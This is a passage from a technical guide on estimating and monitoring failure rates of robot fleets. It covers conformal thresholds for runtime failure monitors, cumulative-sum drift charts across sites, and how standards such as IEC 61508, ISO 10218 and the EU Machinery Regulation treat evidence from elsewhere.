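With 50 runs and a δ of 10%, k is 46. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking, and five of them are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5/51, or just under 10%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses essentially this method, with a separate threshold for each task.

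Small calibration sets weaken the method's false-alarm guarantee. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score allows a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11. Agia set the threshold for the real chair at the 95th percentile of ten runs, which is too few to guarantee a 5% rate. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs an operator might have collected. With one particular set of 50 runs, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

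The new run must also be exchangeable with the calibration runs, as sites must be for partial pooling. Moving the robot to site F, remounting a camera or updating the policy could each break this assumption. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold when conditions change or when there is dependence over time. A new instruction could cause the same problem for *FailureSpot* (2026), which calibrates its detector for generalist policies on successful runs of tasks already seen.

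Römer and colleagues set target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but with a constant threshold their monitor flagged an average of 13% of successful runs. This was probably mainly because most test runs had changed conditions, though calibrating the monitor on the same runs used to train it may also have contributed. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes as a possible remedy.

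Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only false alarms. The constant threshold caught 59% of failures. In their best results, Römer and colleagues caught over 90% with a threshold that varied during the run, but that threshold has no such guarantee.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In the box-closing test, the distance detector classed every image as unfamiliar under the changed conditions and flagged every run, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", since a system may handle a new situation safely.

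Robots can also fail in familiar scenes. *EqC* (2026) points out that robots often fail in ordinary set-ups because an object slips, something blocks the view, or small control errors add up. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, add that a model may fail on rare inputs even when overall conditions match its training. In one of Römer and colleagues' tests, a robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape. Twisting the rope beforehand made it spring back after the robot put it down, but the twist wasn't visible in the first image.

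*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different monitors detect errors in a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against stated limits. Another flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. A third looked for unusual values inside the model. The model made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 simulated images.

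| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | 20.5% | 22% |
| Unusual image properties | 19.1% | 21% |
| Unusual values inside the model | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would have given 20.2% in the last column, so the checks on limits and image properties were barely better than chance at finding errors. With all three monitors, the error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%.

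The monitor inside the model did best on these images but poorly on damaged ones. When Dario and colleagues added heavy visual noise, the model made errors in 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The simple check of image properties rejected every noisy image, so an operator has a reason to use both.

A limit check has a different purpose from a failure predictor. If a limit check stops a tote robot at a 5% ramp that the robot could have climbed safely, the alarm is still correct, because the operator has no ramp data to support a failure rate there. A failure predictor that stops a robot during a carry that would have succeeded has made a mistake.

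Adding examples of harmless changes to a monitor's training data can reduce such mistakes. In *CheckVLA* (2026), this reduced needless interventions under harmless changes from 14.8% to 6.5% of runs, while the share of real problems caught in time fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Tests of the monitor should include kinds of change that were absent from its training data. Otherwise, it may pass because it has learned to recognise a particular change, such as a blurred image, instead of an approaching failure.

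### False alarms in one shift

Suppose ten tote robots work a ten-hour shift and make 20 carries an hour each, or 2,000 in all. A failure predictor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per carry would raise about 100 false alarms, one every six minutes. If each takes three minutes to check, they would occupy one person for half the shift.

Site A's robots lost their grip 40 times in 200,000 carries, or 0.4 times per shift. A predictor that caught 90% of these losses would raise about 280 false alarms for each correct one. Only a tenth of the losses led to a tote falling where people walk, so the predictor would raise about 2,800 false alarms for each of those it caught. Staff would probably start clearing alarms without looking.

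Reducing false alarms to one per shift requires a rate of 1 in 2,000 carries. Conformal prediction can guarantee that rate with 1,999 successful carries, about one shift's work, although the operator should spread them over several weeks to cover different conditions. The threshold would then be the highest score in those carries, so the monitor might miss most failures.

A compromise is to use the 5% threshold only in crowded aisles and the stricter one elsewhere. If a tenth of carries are in crowded aisles, this gives about 11 false alarms per shift. But half of A's drops happened in quiet aisles, where the stricter threshold could miss them.

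Operators should also ask whether a supplier's false-alarm rate is per carry or per check. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 1,800 checks in a three-minute carry. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, 16% of carries would have at least one.

### What has to follow an alarm

The failure rate for the covered domain remains valid only if the policy stops operating when the robot leaves that domain. The stop must also be safe. A tote robot should slow down and lower its load, since cutting the power could cause the drop that the alarm was meant to prevent. Control then passes to a person, or to a simpler controller with its own safety evidence. The policy should restart only when the readings are back within the covered ranges.

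The log should record the time, the reading or score that caused the alarm, the policy version, and what happened next. Time outside the covered domain starts when the reading crosses the limit, even if the robot takes another minute to stop. The operator removes that time from the covered exposure and any drops during it from the covered drop count, and reports both separately.

The same rule for excluding time must apply to hours with and without drops. Someone who investigates only the drops can find something unusual about almost any of them. If F had two drops in 1,000 hours and staff excluded both for such reasons, the 95% upper bound would fall from 6.3 to 3 drops per 1,000 hours without any change in the robots. The operator should exclude time only for conditions that it listed in advance and measured throughout.

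Alarms from a failure predictor need different treatment because they pick out the hours when drops are most likely. Suppose a predictor would have flagged 500 of A's 10,000 hours, including those with three of the four drops. Removing these hours would leave one drop in 9,500 hours, or 0.11 per 1,000, about a quarter of A's measured rate of 0.4. The lower rate would be right only for robots that stop at every alarm in time to prevent the drop. A's measured rate is the better guide for robots without a predictor and for sites where staff override the alarms. If the recorded conditions were within the covered domain, the time before the alarm should stay in the exposure, and the alarm should be logged as a separate event.

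People may still be at risk after the handover, even though that time does not count as exposure for the policy. Another robot could hurt someone who walks into an aisle to free a stopped one, so the operator should also count contacts during recoveries.

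## Detecting drift across a fleet

A tote robot that works 100 hours a week and drops totes at the fleet's combined rate, 0.64 per 1,000 hours, will drop one about every 16 weeks. If its rate doubled, it would drop one about every eight weeks, and it would take years of that robot's data to distinguish the change from bad luck. If the rate doubled across a hundred such robots, their combined drops would rise from about six a week to about thirteen.

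Suppose the fleet has grown to ten sites with ten robots each, so each site logs 1,000 robot hours a week and the fleet logs 10,000. The operator then has enough hours to look for drift, which is a change over time in the mix of conditions or in the failure rate itself.

### Telling a new mix from a new rate

Either kind of drift can change a site's overall rate. If the share of crowded hours at site A rose from 10% to 32.5%, the site's overall rate would double from 0.4 to 0.8 drops per 1,000 hours, even if the robots performed as before in each kind of aisle. The two kinds of drift can also cancel each other out. If the rates in quiet and crowded aisles both rose by half while the share of crowded hours fell from 10% to 2.5%, the overall rate would stay at 0.4.

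Watching the conditions alone isn't enough, because many changes are harmless and a failure rate can rise without any change in the recorded conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a sensor mounting that wears and vibrates more, and a software module that supplies a temperature in the wrong unit.

Failure predictors on individual robots can't be relied on to fill this gap, because the same changes may affect them too. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four generalist policies on real arms. They measured how often a predictor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would give 50%. The predictor scored 62% on the task it was trained on, but 54% after a switch to a new task and a new version of the policy. Refitting its last layer after each run raised this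 to 66%, using only whether the run had succeeded, which somebody had to record.

Each week, the operator should compare the hours in each condition with the old mix, and the number of drops with the number expected from those hours. A simple plot is usually enough to compare the hours, because there are thousands of them. There are only a few drops, so comparing them requires a method that adds up weak evidence over many weeks.

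### The cumulative-sum chart

The standard method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from the 1950s. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, it works as follows:

1. Choose the increase worth detecting, ρ. For a doubling, ρ is 2.
2. Calculate m, the number of drops expected this week at the old rates, by multiplying the hours in each condition by the old rate in that condition and adding the results.
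3. Count the week's drops, x, and calculate the score x ln ρ − (ρ − 1)m.
4. Add the score to a running total. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

The score comes from the Poisson formula. A count of x is ρˣe^(−(ρ−1)m) times as probable at the increased rate as at the old one, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. At a site with 0.64 expected drops a week, a week without a drop scores −0.64, and each drop adds 0.69. Six weeks might look like this:

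| Week | Drops | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.64 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.44 | 1.60 |

With a threshold of 5, the three drops in week 6 do not trigger an alarm. The reset in step 4 stops a long good period from lowering the total so far that it hides a later rise. This is equivalent to starting a new test every week and using the one with the highest total. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), if the distributions before and after the change are known, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same average time between false alarms.

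Recalculating m every week separates the two kinds of drift. If site A becomes more crowded, m rises with the number of drops, and the total stays low. Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020) use a chart of this kind for calls to a French insurer in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*. Whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97% of the variation in daily calls, so a chart with a fixed expected count would have been useless. They warn that a seasonal pattern missing from the expected count can exaggerate or hide a real change. For the tote fleet, a busy season with more people in the aisles could do the same if nobody recorded the crowding.

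### How long detection takes

After the rate has risen by a factor of ρ, the average weekly count is ρm, so the average weekly score is

I = m(ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1)

This is the information per week, or how quickly the evidence builds up. The total must reach h and rises by I per week on average, so the delay is about h/I. If the failure rate doubles, I is 0.386m. At one site, with m = 0.64 and h = 5, I is 0.247 and the delay is about 20 weeks.

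| Events counted | Hours per week | Expected events per week | Information per week | Delay in detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops at one site | 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.247 | 20 weeks |
| Drops across the fleet | 10,000 | 6.4 | 2.47 | 2 weeks |
| Lost grips across the fleet | 10,000 | 40 | 15.5 | 2 days |
| Injuries across the fleet, at 1 per million hours | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 25 years |

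The formula ignores the reset at zero, and the reset shortens the delay slightly. For a chart updated after every drop, an exact calculation gives a delay of 17 weeks at one site and 21 years for injuries. While the rate is unchanged, a chart with this threshold gives a false alarm about once every 590 events, or about every 18 years for one site's drops and every 21 months for the fleet's.

In every row, the chart reaches the threshold about 26 events after the rate doubles. That may be tolerable for dropped totes, but for injuries it means about 26 people would be hurt before the alarm, about half of them because of the increase. To detect a doubled injury rate within a year, the operator would need about 250,000 robot hours a week, or 2,500 robots. Larger increases are easier to detect, and a chart designed for a tenfold rise would detect one after about 36 weeks and four injuries.

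A chart of injuries therefore can't reveal a moderate rise in time to protect people. The operator has to investigate every injury and also chart a more common event that tends to precede injuries, such as a lost grip. The table assumes the ratio at site A, which was ten lost grips for every tote that fell where people walk. Charting lost grips can reveal a rise in injuries only if the cause affects both. If robots started carrying totes over a walkway, injuries could rise while lost grips stayed the same.

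The chart is also slower to detect a gradual rise. If the fleet's drop rate doubled evenly over a year, the average score would stay negative until the rate had risen by 44%, around week 23. The total would reach 5 at about week 34, when the rate had risen by 65%.

All these delays assume that the operator knows the old rate. A chart set up for a rate of 0.64 would raise a false alarm after about a year on average at a site where the true rate had always been 0.95, the upper bound on the fleet's rate. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, present a method that does not require the old rate to be known. It calculates one interval forwards from the start of the record and another backwards from the latest observation, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The method still needs enough data from before the change, because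 it cannot distinguish a rate that rises in the second week of operation from one that was always high.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data, at a time chosen beforehand. An operator who repeats a 5% test every week risks another false alarm each time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they recalculated it after each new observation, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

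Their own test remains valid however often someone checks it. It has three parts:

1. From the old record, calculate an upper bound U on the old failure rate.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound L on the average failure rate since monitoring began. A special formula makes the probability that L is ever too high, at any time, no more than a chosen value.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U by more than a tolerance, which can be a fixed amount or a percentage.

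If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the test runs for years and the new conditions aren't stable. The tolerance keeps harmless changes from triggering an alarm, because a new condition that doesn't change the failure rate can't raise L above the limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others, and shifted or otherwise repositioned the digits in the rest. Only repositioning the digits consistently caused an alarm, though a person would probably judge it the least serious of the three changes. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did enough harm to trigger the test.

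The test can miss a large increase in a robot fleet's failure rate when the old record is short, because it sets its limit from an upper bound on the old rate. With an upper bound of 0.95 drops per 1,000 hours and a tolerance of 50%, the tote fleet's limit would be 1.4, so a doubling from 0.64 to 1.28 should not trigger an alarm. The test also responds slowly to later changes, because it averages over the whole period since monitoring began. If the rate doubled after 100 normal weeks, the average would take another 100 weeks to reach one and a half times the old rate.

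Starting a new test at every step solves the averaging problem but gives up the lifetime guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the combined procedure guarantees only an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm. An operator might use the original test for the first months at a new site, when any alarm would be expensive, and a cumulative-sum chart after that.

### Using predictions when few outcomes are checked

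These tests need true outcomes, and a person may have to watch a video to tell whether a robot placed a tote correctly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to cases where people check only a small share of outcomes. A second model predicts the unchecked outcomes, and prediction-powered inference, described earlier for simulated trials, uses the checked ones to correct the model's average error.

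Each time step in the experiments had one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. In one test, noise gradually added to photographs pushed a classifier's error rate past the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 when using only the checked cases, so the delay fell by a fifth. A method with no checked cases raised no alarm during the experiment. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without them.

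How much predictions shorten the delay depends on their quality. With the weakest predictor in the language-model test and a fixed weight on its predictions, the alarm came at step 528, which was almost no improvement. With the strongest predictor and a weight that adapted to past errors, it came at step 450, which cut the delay by about a third. Predictions can also lengthen the delay, because the corrected estimate can take a wider range of values than a plain failure rate, and the bound has to allow for that range. The experiments used a false-alarm limit of 25%, so an operator who wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

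Zhang and colleagues suggest robotics as an application but did not test robots. The method should suit common failures, such as missed grasps, but would do little for dropped totes, which are rarer. At 20 carries an hour, a rate of 0.64 drops per 1,000 hours is one drop in about 31,000 carries. Staff who checked a random sixteenth of one site's carries would see a drop about once every 25 weeks, too seldom to correct the predictions. Staff would do better to check every carry that the second model flags as a possible drop, plus a random sample of the rest to find out how many drops it misses.

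### Alarms from many sites

A fleet chart can miss a serious problem at one site. If the drop rate doubled at one of the ten sites, the fleet's rate would rise by only 10%. The average score on the fleet chart would stay negative unless the rate at that site rose to more than five times its old value. The operator therefore needs a chart for each site as well. *Adaptive Resources Allocation CUSUM for Binomial Count Data Monitoring* (2022) uses this design to detect local outbreaks of COVID-19, with one total for each region and an alarm when the largest total crosses the threshold.

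Each site's chart should use that site's own expected rate, because the true rates differ between sites. Site D's partially pooled rate is 1.42 drops per 1,000 hours. A chart that used 0.64 as the expected rate there would raise an alarm after about 15 weeks even if the robots' performance had not changed.

More charts mean more false alarms. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a false alarm is about equally likely in any week. If the sites are independent, their false-alarm rates add up. If one chart gives a false alarm every 18 years on average, ten would give one about every 21 months, and a hundred would give one about every nine weeks.

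A higher threshold fixes this with a moderate increase in detection delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer, which compensates for having ten charts, and lengthens the delay at each site from 20 weeks to about 30. *Sequential change-point detection for mutually exciting point processes over networks* (2021) obtains a similar exponential result for events that can trigger one another, but leaves a full proof of the delay for later work.

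Busy sites produce more events, so they also need higher thresholds than quiet ones to have equally few false alarms per year. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* sets a limit for each hospital by simulating its number of patients and their risks. The results can look unfair, since one large hospital stayed within its limit although a third of its observations were adverse events, while a smaller one with 29% triggered an alarm. A robot fleet's operator might prefer to use the same threshold at every site and accept more false alarms at the busiest, where a real rise in failures would endanger more people.

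### One update, every robot

A software update can change the failure rate at every site on the same day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an update that Tesla released late on 23 October 2021 to drivers in a limited test of its driving software. By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. BGR's *Tesla Full Self-Driving bug forces company to recall 11704 cars* reports that Tesla cancelled the release, disabled the two functions and restored the old software where it could. Tesla began sending out a corrected version on 25 October.

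SlashGear's *Roomba Robotic Vacuum Cleaner Software Fix Promised In The Coming Weeks* reports that owners blamed one update for navigation faults in two models of robot vacuum cleaner, with one robot spinning around erratically. The manufacturer, iRobot, now says it releases each new version over a few weeks.

A gradual release limits the damage from a fault that is obvious within hours, as Tesla's was. It helps less with a moderate rise in the failure rate. If an update doubled the drop rate, the chart would raise an alarm after about 13 extra drops, whether the operator updated one site or all ten. That would take 20 weeks with one site and two weeks with ten. But a gradual release gives staff more time to investigate each drop, and they may find the cause before the chart reaches its threshold.

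It also allows a fair comparison. If half the robots at each site keep the old version, both groups work in the same season, with the same totes and crowds, so a difference in drop rates probably comes from the update. This comparison is slower because it has to estimate both rates. With 5,000 hours a week on each version, detecting a doubling would take about nine weeks, instead of four for a chart that compares the updated robots with a known old rate. The longer wait is worthwhile if other conditions are changing too.

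Robots can also fail together for reasons other than a shared update. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a one-day run in which 96 robots logged 660 robot hours and 30 faults. It groups faults that began within two minutes of each other, which leaves 19 incidents. In one of these, a computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots. Entering that incident as four faults would add 2.8 to the total on a chart designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate, more than half the threshold. The chart, like the pooled estimates, should therefore count incidents rather than individual faults.

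### Changes in what people report

An apparent rise in the failure rate may come from better reporting. If staff recorded half of all drops in the first year and every drop in the second, the measured rate would double even if the robots dropped items just as often as before. Worse reporting is more dangerous because it can hide a real rise. If staff who had recorded every drop grew tired and recorded only half, the true rate could double without changing the measured rate.

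Hospitals also need to detect drift. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used routine records to track the number of newborns with low Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth. The charts signalled a rise in a year with 27 such babies, ten more than expected. The paper recommends starting any investigation by checking the data's accuracy, since a signal shows only that the recorded rate has changed.

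A robot fleet's sensors can provide a second count of failures. For example, a gripper's force sensor registers a sudden loss of load even if nobody reports it. The operator can track the share of these sensor events that staff also report. If that share changes while the number of sensor events stays level, the reporting has probably changed rather than the robots. Sensors also drift, so someone should still check a random sample of video every month.

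### How an alarm should change the claimed rate

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write an update strategy before deployment, covering the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its effects and how to correct the problem. A strategy for failure rates should also specify what happens to the rate the operator has been quoting.

If only the mix of conditions has changed, the operator should reweight the old rates. With a crowded share of 32.5%, site A's claimed rate becomes 0.8 drops per 1,000 hours, and the effective sample size of its original 10,000 hours falls to 6,400 hours. Any condition outside the covered domain still needs its own tests.

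If a site's chart raises an alarm and the records are accurate, the operator should stop quoting the old rate for that site. The time when the total last left zero is a reasonable estimate of when the rise began, and the drops since then give a provisional new rate. This rate will tend to be too high, because an alarm is more likely when chance adds extra drops to a real rise. The operator can use it to decide whether to slow the robots down, but the long-term claim should use hours logged after the alarm. A decline in drops soon after an alarm is weak evidence that a repair has worked, since some decline is likely even without a repair.

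An alarm at one site may also affect claims about other sites. If the cause is a worn floor in only one warehouse, the other sites can keep their rates. But an unforeseen local cause shows that warehouses can differ more than the operator had assumed, so the upper value for the failure rate at a site that has not yet opened should rise. If alarms at several sites follow an update, the operator should withdraw the claim for the new version at every site. The old version's record remains valid for robots that return to it.

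If the cause was a change in reporting, the operator has to correct the old count as well as the new one. If staff had been missing half the drops, for example, the fleet's original count of 18 should have been about 36, and the claimed rate should have been about 1.3 per 1,000 hours.

A chart without an alarm is a reason to keep the claimed rate, but not to lower it. Any reduction has to be based on the additional hours and events. For rare injuries, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the rate has not risen. If the tote fleet's injury rate had doubled, its chart would probably still show no alarm after ten years.

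## What standards and regulators accept as evidence from elsewhere

An operator may have to convince a safety assessor or a regulator that site A's record is evidence about site F. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and software safety systems, allows engineers to use operating experience from elsewhere under strict conditions. The robot standards mostly require someone to assess each application and site, and none appears to set a maximum rate of injuries or other hazardous events.

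### Proven in use

Engineers usually comply with IEC 61508 by following its rules while they develop a component, but they can instead try to show that the component is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation is good enough evidence of its reliability. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces the requirements for this from the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. If they differ in any way, engineers must show through analysis and testing that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough. They also need enough data to support the claimed failure rate and an adequate system for collecting failure reports. They may use only those functions of the component that meet these requirements, much as an operator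 might limit a robot's hazard claim to a list of tasks.

The amount of data depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. In part 7 of the standard, IEC (2000) gives the following figures for functions that operate continuously:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
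|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 95% column comes from applying the first section's zero-event formula to the strictest rate in each range. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests a reason for using the strictest rate, which is that one component should account for only about a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function. The car industry's equivalent standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, so 12 million hours are enough where IEC 61508 requires 30 million.

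Engineers can add up hours from several sites only if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. Site F would have trouble meeting the second condition because its aisles will be crowded far more often than site A's. Reweighting could correct for the difference, but IEC's guidance doesn't include it, so the operator would have to persuade an assessor to accept it.

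### Why a retrained policy struggles to qualify

A fleet of 100 tote robots logs 10,000 hours a week, so it would need nearly six years to reach the 3 million hours required for SIL 1. If the operator released a retrained policy every three months, each release would log only about 130,000 hours, or 4% of the requirement. Reaching 3 million hours in three months would take about 2,300 robots, and none of them could have a dangerous failure. The operator could still use the old release's record in the conservative calculation described earlier for new versions, but that record doesn't meet IEC's condition that the versions be identical.

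These levels apply to safety functions, such as stopping when someone comes too close. The operator would do better to assign that function to a laser scanner, whose software seldom changes, than to the learned policy. The IEC also considers its method particularly suitable for operating systems, compilers and similar software, which are very different from a robot policy.

Even an unchanged program can fail in a new setting. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) illustrates this with an invented temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a failure. The sensor normally works at about 100°C. When a fault in the plant heats it to 500°C, staff shut the plant down and the sensor restarts. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes every day without shutting down. The supplier has also replaced some chips with a new model that produces more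 error messages in the heat. The messages fill a small area of memory that restarts had always cleared, and the sensor begins to fail about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure only about once in ten years.

Both plants were within the sensor's specification, and an assessor had judged them "sufficiently similar". Ladkin argues that the standard should be stricter, because the statistics require the same distribution of inputs. Two robot sites within the same operational design domain may therefore still be too different for their hours to be added together.

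Repairing the sensor's software creates a new version, and the old version's record can't be applied to it. In the story, the supplier separates the faulty logging code from the code that processes temperatures, rewrites the logging code and verifies both. A learned policy is much harder to divide this way, because one network may produce all the robot's movements.

The reporting condition is easier for a robot fleet to meet. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, which includes recorded hours in use, software revision records and a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. Analog Devices warns that ordinary field records often miss failures because a backup hid them, the consequences were minor or the fault disappeared before anyone could reproduce it. Counting spare parts in storage can also inflate the recorded hours. Robots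 that log their own working hours, software versions and sudden losses of load avoid some of these problems.

Some details of the guidance on "proven in use" may soon change. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on a third edition of part 7 closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition revises that guidance with new wording, explanations and examples.

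### Who has to assess a robot's new site

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robot arms. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, treats a robot as an incomplete machine, because its hazards also depend on what it is used for. Part 2 covers these hazards and applies to integrators, the companies that build robots into working installations. An integrator therefore can't rely only on the manufacturer's assessment of the arm, and if the same arm moves from packing boxes to welding, someone has to assess the hazards of welding.

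ISO 10218 doesn't cover the movement of mobile platforms that carry robot arms. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, explains that the series divides the work between three parties:

- The manufacturer designs the robot for a "specified operating environment" and documents that environment.
- The integrator adapts the robot, or a fleet of robots, to a particular application and place.
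- The user keeps the application safe in daily operation.

The Association for Advancing Automation, or A3 (2026), published the third and newest part on 23 April 2026. It covers risk assessment and how users should manage changes to the application and to the "current operating environment". ISO's driving standard similarly distinguishes the conditions a vehicle is designed for from those around it at a given moment. For the tote fleet, a new walkway through an aisle would be a change for the user to assess, even if the robots and their software stayed the same.

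The standards for some newer kinds of robot are unfinished. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged ones. Such a robot may fall if it loses power, so switching it off may be dangerous. In June 2026 the standard was a draft at stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on the text. ISO plans a separate second part on integration, so even when the first part is finished, it won't explain how to assess a humanoid at a particular site. ISO's broader *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* was still a working draft and also leaves integration to a later part.

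Both drafts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products. Complying with them would therefore only weakly support moving a robot from a warehouse to a home.

Numerical limits can apply to individual safety functions. ISO 10218-1 has performance requirements for functions such as emergency stops, and engineers commonly express these as a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. But a scanner that reliably stops the robot when someone comes close may do nothing to prevent a dropped tote. The operator has to decide in the risk assessment what drop rate is acceptable, and A's record is evidence about how likely a drop is.

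### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects, including a new conformity assessment. A software change can count, but only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
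2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Moving an unmodified tote robot from A to F would not normally qualify, because the machine stays the same. Employers would still have to assess the new workplace.

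Retraining can make a robot's old failure rate invalid without being a substantial modification. Suppose an operator retrains the policy on its own recordings, without the manufacturer's involvement, and the drop rate doubles. The change meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only if the robot now needs protective measures of the kinds listed. If the manufacturer had planned the update, the change would not meet the first condition. The legal test determines whether someone must repeat the conformity assessment, and the operator needs a separate test to determine whether old failure data still apply.

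### Reusing part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the deployment.

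Retraining the component would normally mean repeating all six stages, because even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to repeat only some of the work:

1. While building the first safety case, engineers identify the assumptions it depends on and set up monitors for them. If they trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect other voices.
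2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to change the model, experts decide which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may be able to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it.
3. If retraining is necessary, engineers try to limit how much of the model changes, for instance by keeping some layers of the network fixed. They then repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

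If engineers add pictures of a new kind of object, they have to justify the new data and labels, but may not need to re-examine the old data. For the tote fleet, the work might divide as follows:

| Part of the safety case | Same policy at a new site | Retrained policy at the same site |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Check for new ones, such as ramps | Keep if the work is unchanged, but check for new behaviour |
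| Review of the training data | Keep | Keep for old data and review new data |
| Measured failure rates | Reweight where the conditions match, and test the rest | Measure again |
| Laser scanner tests | Keep, but check stopping distances | Keep if speeds and loads are unchanged |
| Thresholds for runtime monitors | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |

If some layers stay fixed, engineers still need to test the new policy's behaviour, because changing even one layer can affect all the robot's movements. They can keep their records of the old data.

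The proposal is also incomplete. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assessing a model trained in increments, and the proposal gives no guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use. AMLAS itself focuses on models trained offline from labelled examples, and mainly on traditional rather than generative models. It may fit a policy trained offline from demonstrations reasonably well, but it may not fit a generalist policy built on a large language model.

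### California's freeway restriction

Regulators can also restrict where a system operates instead of withdrawing its permit. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit.

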